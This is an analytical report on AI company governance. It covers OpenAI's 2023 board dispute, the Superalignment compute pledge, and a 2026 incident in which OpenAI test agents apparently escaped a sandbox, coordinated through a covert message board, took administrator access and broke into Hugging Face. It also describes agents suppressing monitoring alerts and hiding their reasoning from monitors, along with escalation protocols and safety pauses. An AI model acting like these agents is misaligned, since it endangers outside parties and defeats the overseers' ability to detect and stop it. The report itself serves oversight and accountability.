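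In another Fortune article (2024), Toner said the board took so long to act because Altman always had an innocent-sounding reason why each incident was no big deal. Any one of these reasons might have been true. Outside directors often can't check an explanation except by asking the person who gave it, so they can only notice that the explanations are accumulating.

Altman told the court that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings. He conceded that trust had broken down, which he attributed partly to "a big difference of opinion". He and Toner also had a personal quarrel over a paper she co-published in October 2023, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever, who was no longer an ally of Altman when he testified, said he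 had found the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported her removal.

The board handled its evidence poorly. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. He had repeated claims about Altman's and Brockman's departures from earlier companies on Murati's word alone, and when asked why he had not checked one of them with Brockman, he said that it hadn't occurred to him. He now thinks second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". But the directors kept their discussions secret because they feared Altman would stop them, so they could not easily ask him or the people around him about what they had been told.

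It also meant that nobody was ready for the announcement. The board gave the public one sentence about candour and no examples. It appointed Murati interim chief executive, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She had supplied much of the case against Altman, but she wanted him to stay, and she testified that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. The remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger. Microsoft offered to take on Altman, Brockman and other staff.

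Sutskever then signed a letter calling for Altman's return, which he said he did to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman came back after employees protested, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The board had full formal power over the chief executive, but most of the staff could have moved to Microsoft within a week, and the directors had given them very little reason to take the board's side.

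### What the WilmerHale review concluded

The new board received the results of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale in March 2024. OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. According to the summary, the lawyers held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust between him and the directors, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. They also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

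OpenAI has relied on this ever since. When Toner made her allegations on the podcast, Taylor, who now chaired the board, repeated the finding about product safety and said the company was disappointed that she kept returning to the matter.

The finding is narrower than it sounds, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive without believing that any particular product is dangerous. Toner and McCauley say roughly that. But if the directors doubted his account of the safety reviews, they had also lost their way of finding out whether a product was dangerous. The summary doesn't mention the three GPT-4 additions or the conversation with Kwon. The full report would show whether WilmerHale looked into them and, if so, what it concluded. In May 2024 the board created its Safety and Security Committee.

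### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before Altman's dismissal, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over the next four years. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.

The wording gave OpenAI a lot of discretion. Suppose the company had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 300 a year later. The pledge would still cover only 20 units, less than 7% of the new total. Because the announcement set no yearly minimum, OpenAI could also have provided almost nothing in the first year and still said it was on course.

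By most accounts the team got little computing power. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never come close to getting 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike had said something similar a few days earlier, when he explained his resignation on social media. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". At the time, departing staff could still lose their vested shares for criticising the company.

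In reply, Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. He did not say how much computing power the team had received, which would have settled the matter and which only OpenAI could have disclosed.

Leike resigned the same week OpenAI launched GPT-4o. The Washington Post later reported complaints that the company had rushed the model's safety tests to meet the launch date. Warren and Trahan quote a former employee who called the work "rushed and not very solid". OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

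### A memo to the directors

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, took his security concerns to the board, according to his unsworn account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. Colleagues and some of the leadership called it helpful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of directors. He said those directors pressed management about security, and management let him know that it was very unhappy with him. Human resources gave him a formal warning.

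OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking. He said the leak was a planning document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company told him that the earlier memo was why it was dismissing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

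Nobody outside the company can tell which version is right. By his account, the memo worked as a warning should, because it reached people with authority over the chief executive and they acted on it. But whatever the company's reasons were, his colleagues would have drawn their own conclusions from what happened next.

### The kinds of failure

| Episode | Main evidence | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
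| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Microsoft's admission; sworn testimony | Bypassed review |
| ChatGPT launch, 2022 | Sworn testimony from two directors; OpenAI disputes its importance | No report upward |
| Three additions to GPT-4, 2022 | Press report | Inaccurate report upward |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Sworn testimony from one first-hand witness | Attempt to bypass review, caught in time |
| 20% pledge, 2023–24 | Company announcement; Leike's public statement; unnamed sources | Promise without resources |
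| Security memo, 2023–24 | Aschenbrenner's account; OpenAI denies the link to his dismissal | Warning received, at a disputed cost to the sender |

The evidence is strongest for the bypassed review in India, which probably did the least harm, and weakest for the inaccurate reports to the board, which were central to the directors' case. This is partly because a skipped review leaves a gap in the records that someone can find later, while a misleading remark in a board meeting leaves only what each person remembers, unless someone asks to see the paperwork, as Toner reportedly did.

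## What happened to the warnings before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026?

The disputes that led to Altman's dismissal in 2023 were mostly about what he had told the board. In 2026 the problems began lower in the company, among staff who had noticed something wrong or feared they would fail to notice it.

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, copies of OpenAI's models working on tasks by themselves, escaped from a sealed-off environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test.

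Most of what outsiders know about the weeks before the break-in comes from OpenAI. On 26 August, it published a technical report on the incident and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both refer to teams and roles without naming anyone, and OpenAI said it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs.

The outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), studied how the agents behaved from 26 June to 13 July, not which employees warned whom. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they described what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, a safety research group. In September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent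 auditing of the failures.

### What staff saw, and who heard about it

The agents' computers could still reach an internal store of software packages, and in May agents began using it as a message board to leave notes for one another. Around 26 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed an agent doing this and also found agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI has not identified the team or said whom it told. The company was training new research models at the time, and whoever ran the training could presumably have stopped it, but OpenAI describes no pause.

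This was probably the most valuable of the early signs, because the models were still learning. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that did most of the damage and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply as training went on. The agents that set up a new message board in July had trained during the weeks when the first one was in use. Stopping in late May would have lost some training time, but by July the model had already learned the behaviour.

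On 27 June a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged something probing the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym and found that agents were using the software store as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI has not explained the staff's reasoning or said who received the advice. It is also unclear whether the staff could have stopped the test themselves or could only recommend stopping it.

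They had only some of the facts. Agents had obtained administrator access to the store the day before, but responders found the evidence of this only on 5 July. The setting must also have made the problem harder to recognise, because in a hacking test an agent that probes a network looks much like an agent doing its job. It was odd, though, that agents with separate tasks were helping one another.

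Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use of the store caused an outage. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised administrator account, and they opened a security incident. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were now dealing with the problem, and they evidently had the power to shut systems down. But OpenAI says the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to them.

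Two groups of staff had already seen the board, one nearly six weeks earlier and the other eight days earlier. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the store's software, about the flaw the agents had exploited. So an outside supplier knew about the flaw while OpenAI's incident leaders did not know that agents had been using the software to talk to one another.

The repair made sense if the problem was a software vulnerability. Rebuilding the store also erased the message board as a side effect. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and OpenAI has not said who approved the restart or what that person knew. Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon. The break-in at Hugging Face began three days later.

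Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. On 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended, another alert flagged unusual activity connected with the software store, and this time OpenAI soon stopped the ExploitGym tests that were running. On 20 July OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack and told Hugging Face, and it announced this publicly a day later. The teams handling the response reported regularly to executive leadership, the first mention of executives in OpenAI's account of events.

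In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI writes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a shorter account of the same date it writes "should". "Should" seems fairer, because some people at OpenAI clearly regarded an escape as a reason to stop. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, recounts that the company had paused internal use of a different model after the model got round its sandbox (a sealed-off environment like the one in the hacking tests). OpenAI restored access weeks later with new monitoring.

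### The two employees' emails

The claim that executives had a warning before July comes from The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), published on 29 September, and none of the evidence above shows it. The article reported that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack to say they were worried about the company's newest models. They thought OpenAI was not doing enough to secure the models and was not monitoring them properly during tests of how advanced they were. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

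The newspaper's reporters saw messages in which the employees set out their worries. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards has weaker support. It comes from the employees themselves, who were not authorised to speak publicly, according to Business Standard's longer reprint of the article (2026).

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He also acknowledged it needed to improve its safety work faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. This account of his reply comes from Yang Liang's summary of the article for the Chinese technology site DoNews (2026), in which Pusateri neither confirms nor disputes the exchange with the two employees.

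OpenAI has since admitted a gap in its monitoring that closely resembles what the employees were worried about. Before the attack, the company had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. These monitors covered many of OpenAI's most advanced training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the hacking tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

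The two employees' advice might not have prevented the attack. The full emails aren't public, and "monitoring" could mean several things. A day's notice would have helped only if the people on call had stopped the tests, and on 27 June they had advised against stopping them.

Nobody has publicly identified the executives who received the emails, so it is not known whether Altman was one of them. Yang reports that, according to employees, Brockman and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and Altman was not deeply involved. If so, he may well never have seen the emails, but a chief executive should at least know about a decision to put a launch date ahead of monitoring.

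It is also not known whether the emails reached the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). In the technical report, OpenAI says that its investigation and repairs have been subject to review through its safety governance, including the SSC and the internal Safety Advisory Group. That statement covers the work done after the attack, not what either body knew in the spring or whether anyone told them about the restart on 7 July.

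### Two different failures

The message board and the emails are easy to run together as "OpenAI ignored the warnings", but they failed in different ways.

Word of the message board did not spread beyond the people who had found it. Nobody has shown that an executive, or even a leader of the incident response, heard about it and chose to carry on. The closest parallel is probably Marshall's handling of the O-ring dispute before the Challenger launch. Classification was also a problem, as it had been with O-ring erosion at NASA. OpenAI acknowledges that unfamiliar behaviour by agents doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, so staff could treat a group of agents exchanging messages as a quirk of one test.

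The emails reached executives, who said no and cited the release schedule, according to the newspaper's own account, although it also wrote that the employees "were ignored". A company can't adopt every safeguard its staff propose, but nothing public shows whether anyone at OpenAI recorded this refusal as a risk acceptance. The emails may have expressed concern rather than set requirements with a deadline, which would have made them easier to turn down.

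The refusal may also have made the other failure more likely, because executives who turn down monitoring get fewer warnings later. With automated monitoring on every test, OpenAI would have depended less on one team happening to notice a strange note in May, or on an on-call responder recognising its importance in June.

### The escalation protocol of August 2026

In the technical report, OpenAI set out a new protocol for escalating misaligned behaviour. The protocol adds to the company's existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan and has four main parts.

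1. **Severity triggers.** OpenAI will define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and what response each level of severity calls for. Its examples include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, and getting round another organisation's security.
2. **Notification.** When the monitors pick up something worrying, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.
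3. **A pause in case of doubt.** If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. **Decision rights.** OpenAI will make clear who can pause or end the work, isolate systems, tell affected outsiders and approve a restart. It will also specify which teams must take part in the response.

If everything works as planned, a pause should follow within about an hour of the monitor detecting a severe problem, whereas two weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the break-in. OpenAI was also building a system to end a test automatically if the people it paged did not respond within a short time.

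Under the 30-minute rule, staff need a good reason to continue, and uncertainty is a reason to stop. Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite burden of proof before Challenger's launch, when they had to show that launching was unsafe.

| Warning | What happened | What the protocol would probably change |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees the message board | No recorded escalation | Coordination between agents is one of OpenAI's examples of a trigger, so the team should have to report it |
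| 27 June: alert from the monitoring tool | On-call staff advise against stopping | Staff would probably pause, if they rated the alert as severe |
| 5–7 July: security incident and restart | Leaders repair the software without knowing about the board | Someone with a defined right to approve restarts would have to agree, but might still not know about the board |
| Employees' emails, months earlier | Executives refuse | Nothing |

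The 30-minute rule in the second row depends on whether an alert is a false alarm, so it won't help when responders consider a real alert unimportant. The alert of 27 June was real, and responders knew that agents were passing messages and moving through the network, but they judged that this didn't justify stopping the test. For cases like this, OpenAI needs severity triggers clear enough to override the judgment of the person on call, and on 26 August it was still developing them.

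The decision rights were also unfinished, because OpenAI, which had reorganised its safety teams in July, did not name the people or posts that would hold them. A right to approve restarts will also do little if the approver sees only the latest incident. On 7 July, the approver would also have needed the findings from late May and 27 June.

The protocol also relies heavily on alerts. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The protocol does cover misbehaviour that employees notice themselves, which is a useful backup, since a person found the message board in May before any alert flagged it.

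On the whole, the protocol is a good answer to the first failure, in which staff knew something and the right leaders did not. It does very little about the second, because all its triggers concern what models do. If someone emails to say that the company isn't watching its models closely enough, they aren't reporting misbehaviour by a model, so nobody is paged and the 30-minute clock doesn't start. The email goes to executives, who can still reply that the launch date comes first.

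OpenAI eventually did roughly what the two employees had apparently wanted. It paused some training in August, and it now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all tests and all training by trial and reward in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, which fixes the gap the employees seem to have pointed out. But it took an attack on another company to prompt this, and the next employee who reports a gap will rely on much the same executives to take it seriously.

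### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

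In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta argues chiefly that the attack was entirely foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, failed to follow its own internal policies, and had a culture that put growth and speed before safety. He says the company "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped.

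"Missed" and "ignored" correspond roughly to the two failures. Missing the signs would have been careless, but ignoring them would mean that OpenAI knew and carried on, which fits better with Bonta's broader allegation that it acted "knowingly". OpenAI's account of the message board supports "missed", at least for its leaders. The emails are closer to "ignored", although they warned about poor monitoring, not about an escape that had already happened.

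Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint contrasts this with the 27 incidents the company had disclosed publicly. Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages to outsiders. No court has yet tested these allegations.

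At least one of the complaint's claims doesn't match OpenAI's version of events. The complaint states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report says the company's own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July and that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face. Neither version reflects well on OpenAI, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days before that alert.

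Pusateri responded that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He told Boone that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. Other companies' models have also broken into real systems during tests, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI's incident leaders didn't know what their colleagues had found.

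The case has barely begun, and there was no sign of a ruling by early December. On 22 November Bonta repeated in his weekly newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In August Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and several others asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. If any of these cases reaches an exchange of evidence, lawyers will be able to ask for the two employees' emails and find out who received them.

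## When have AI chief executives slowed down or held back for safety, and what moved them?

OpenAI turned down the two employees who emailed its executives about weak monitoring, but it paused some of its training within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the training of its next model. It is fairly clear what each company held back, but much less clear who persuaded its leaders, or whether anyone had to.

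### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In August, OpenAI paused some workloads that could run code or reach the internet after the Hugging Face attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Li (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*, reported that a few days of tests on its new model, Astra, had shown large advances in coding and hacking. OpenAI then partly paused work on Astra on 7 August and also delayed its wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

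The Astra decision is the best example so far of a framework threshold working as intended. OpenAI's rules required a halt only at the Critical level. The company stopped some of the work when it could say only that it "cannot rule out" such capabilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026). Leadership acted within days of the test results. The employees who had emailed months earlier may have been just as right, but they had no test result and, as far as is publicly known, no rule requiring executives to do what they asked.

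On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a broader pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company had halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

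The dates suggest that the threshold did not cause all of this. If the two-week pause was over by 18 August, it began by 4 August, three days before OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra. In that case, the attack is more likely to have triggered the pause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although it said the incident had underlined the urgency. This denial is weak evidence, because a company facing angry senators has an obvious reason to describe its precautions as planned.

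The pause probably cost less than the safeguards that followed. Forlini reports that the 20% computing overhead is an average for only some parts of training. If that training uses 50 of a company's 100 units of computing power, the company must find ten more units by buying chips or doing less of something else. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost", and outside experts estimated that the computing for investigating the attack cost $4 million to $15 million, but nobody outside the company knows the total. The 20% overhead is a better sign of commitment than the two lost weeks because it continues for as long as the controls stay in place.

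OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. The decision is defensible, since the original drafters had never seen a model like Astra. But if leaders can revise a threshold just as a model reaches it, the threshold constrains them only if they choose to keep it.

A second pause followed in September. OpenAI stopped training its strongest models after a research model had taken advantage of a faulty configuration to get some access to the internet, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the suspension lasted 11 days and that training restarted on 1 October. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning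 and internal use of its most advanced models after barring internet access during their training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It is unclear when the large run on hold since August restarted.

The September pause is better evidence of a change at OpenAI than the August one. OpenAI describes no pause after its agents reached the internet in late May. Four months later, it stopped its most important training for a week and a half after what sounds like a similar discovery. Evidently, someone had become more willing to stop training or had gained the authority to do so. It isn't clear what part Altman played in either decision. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke for OpenAI when it briefed reporters in August.

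### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed AI legislation and described some steps the company was taking voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a general halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down enough to steer safely.

The step that got the most attention was Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Amodei explained that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time. The company mainly wanted to improve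 the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

This is structured as a requirement, because training can't start until the company meets a standard. But Amodei did not define the standard in that passage, so outsiders will find it hard to judge in January whether Anthropic has met it. He did say the company would wait longer if its progress was unsatisfactory.

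Anthropic had also held back models it had already trained. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The company had found that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. It had also limited staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The release pause is the most ordinary of the three decisions and perhaps the most reassuring, because the company checked a safeguard, found it inadequate and delayed the launches. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, including two it had released on 9 November, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier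 Claude model pretraining to January*.

Two months earlier, in September, Amodei had given some of his reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that investing in safety was no longer enough unless progress in capabilities also slowed. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

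He was also under pressure from several groups. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, because competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Voters had just shown their unease about AI in the midterm elections, and Democratic leaders in Congress were promising regulation.

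Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much any of these mattered, or whether the safety staff asked for the delay. A spokesperson had mentioned the delay to Axios six days before the essay, so the company did not invent it for the essay. The chief executive had been calling for a slowdown since September and presumably needed little persuading in November. Anthropic had by then dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, so the delay looks more like a choice by its leadership than the result of a binding rule.

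It is also hard to tell how much the company gave up by pausing. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seem not to have minded, as the shares rose 15.9% that day, although rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough at Anthropic were also circulating. One commenter on the LessWrong post asked how anyone could tell a real pause from a natural gap between training runs, which a company might spend refining models it had just pretrained. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the announcement if it were a cover for racing ahead.

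The staff transfers are more convincing evidence that Anthropic wanted more than good publicity, since it could have announced the delay without moving anyone. Nolan reports that the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees from building models to safety and security for an indefinite period, and was now transferring more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

### What six weeks buys

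The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Rojas notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and that Amodei expects it to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

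Anthropic's other promise may have more effect. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland's median estimate is that keeping this promise throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

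Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticized Amodei's offer of 14 days. He compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and likened the offer to slowing down to 85 km/h.

These criticisms partly miss the stated purpose of the pretraining delay, which was to make one model better aligned and harder to steal. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. But Amodei has also argued for slowing down to gain time. Gould and Bostock point out that in September he wrote of gaining "an extra year or two", and two or three days is a tiny part of that.

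So a chief executive can do what the safety staff ask and still leave the larger danger almost unchanged. One company can meet a requirement to secure its model weights before training, but no requirement addressed to Amodei alone can slow down OpenAI.

### What employees told Axios

Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought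 researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

Several employees said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that leaders would put profits first. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

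Anthropic's point is a good one. The employees debated, in part, whether to reserve the strongest models for internal use, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on unreleased models. Neither reply addressed the complaint about executives, though a spokesperson would find it hard to do so convincingly.

Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how many employees hold these views, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. The executives' public statements also cast some doubt on the claim that they are out of touch. Altman called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and Amodei was by then arguing for a slowdown. Perhaps employees and executives disagree less about the danger than about what their own company should give up when its competitors haven't agreed to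 give up anything. If so, better briefings for the chief executive won't resolve the disagreement.

### Judging responsiveness from public cases

Li described the Astra pause as one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back a model's development over security. A few decisions at two companies are a small sample, and they provide no evidence about the leaders of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. Models from Google and Meta also escaped from tests in 2026, so those companies' leaders had similar reasons to consider a pause.

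The bigger problem is that the public sees an unrepresentative sample of chief executives' answers to safety requests. If a chief executive grants three more weeks of testing before anyone has announced a launch date, reporters have no missed deadline to notice. The same is true if OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee quietly requests a delay. Refusals tend to become public when an angry employee leaks them or something goes wrong, and acceptances when the company decides to announce them.

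This can be misleading. In a hypothetical example, the safety staff at each of two companies send their chief executive 50 requirements in a year.

| Answer to the requirement | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and announced | 2 | 2 |
| Accepted quietly | 40 | 8 |
| Refused and leaked | 3 | 3 |
| Refused quietly | 5 | 37 |

Company A's chief executive accepted 84% of the requirements and Company B's accepted 20%, but outsiders see the same two acceptances and three refusals at both companies.

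Even a full count of the safety requests a chief executive accepted and refused could mislead. Safety staff who expect a refusal may ask only for what they think they can get, which would make the executive look very accommodating. Some acceptances also tell us little about whether the executive listened to safety staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways that aren't obvious from outside.

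None of the decisions at OpenAI or Anthropic is clearly a case in which the chief executive wanted to go ahead, the safety staff objected with no attack in the news and no threshold to point to, and the company waited. Such a case would be the most informative. In August OpenAI had both a threshold and a public disaster, in September it had a new escape, and Amodei already wanted to slow down. The decisions do show that AI companies can stop expensive work at short notice and survive, which weakens the excuse that competition makes any pause impossible. But we can't tell from them how a company would respond in an ordinary week to a safety request its chief executive didn't want.

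Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. If outside evaluators working inside the companies could also see the requirements that safety staff send to company leaders and the answers they get, they could publish the totals without revealing anything about the models.

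## What should a safety requirement say, and what counts as an answer?

Outside evaluators could count a company's safety requirements and the answers to them only if everyone agreed on what a requirement and an answer look like. A standard form would define both, and would take the sender perhaps an hour to fill in.

### Turning a worry into a requirement

Suppose a researcher writes to the chief executive: "I'm worried that we aren't monitoring the new training run properly. The agents are doing some odd things, and someone should look into it before it goes much further." This message raises a concern, but it isn't a requirement, because it doesn't say what could go wrong, who should investigate, or how far the run can go before they do.

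A requirement that somebody can act on has seven parts. Here is the same worry in that form, with invented details.

| Part | The rewritten requirement |
|---|---|
| Danger | Agents in this run can execute code and reach the company's internal software store. If they learn to escape their sandbox, nobody will notice, and further training may strengthen the habit. |
| Evidence and uncertainty | No automated monitor covers the run. An engineer read 200 of the day's 40,000 transcripts, chosen at random, and found three in which an agent left notes for other agents. The true number is probably between 120 and 1,700 a day. Nobody knows yet whether the notes do any harm. |
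| Action | Cut off the software store today. Monitor every transcript from Friday, which needs about 15% more computing power. |
| Who must decide | The chief executive, because the head of research has no spare chips. The chief operating officer decides if the chief executive is out of reach. |
| Deadline | Thursday at 6 pm, six hours before the agents move on to harder tasks. |
| Default action | If no answer has come by then, the on-call engineer pauses the run. |
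| Test for closing the matter | The monitor has covered every transcript for three days and caught at least 18 of 20 planted examples. Someone outside the training team checks this. |

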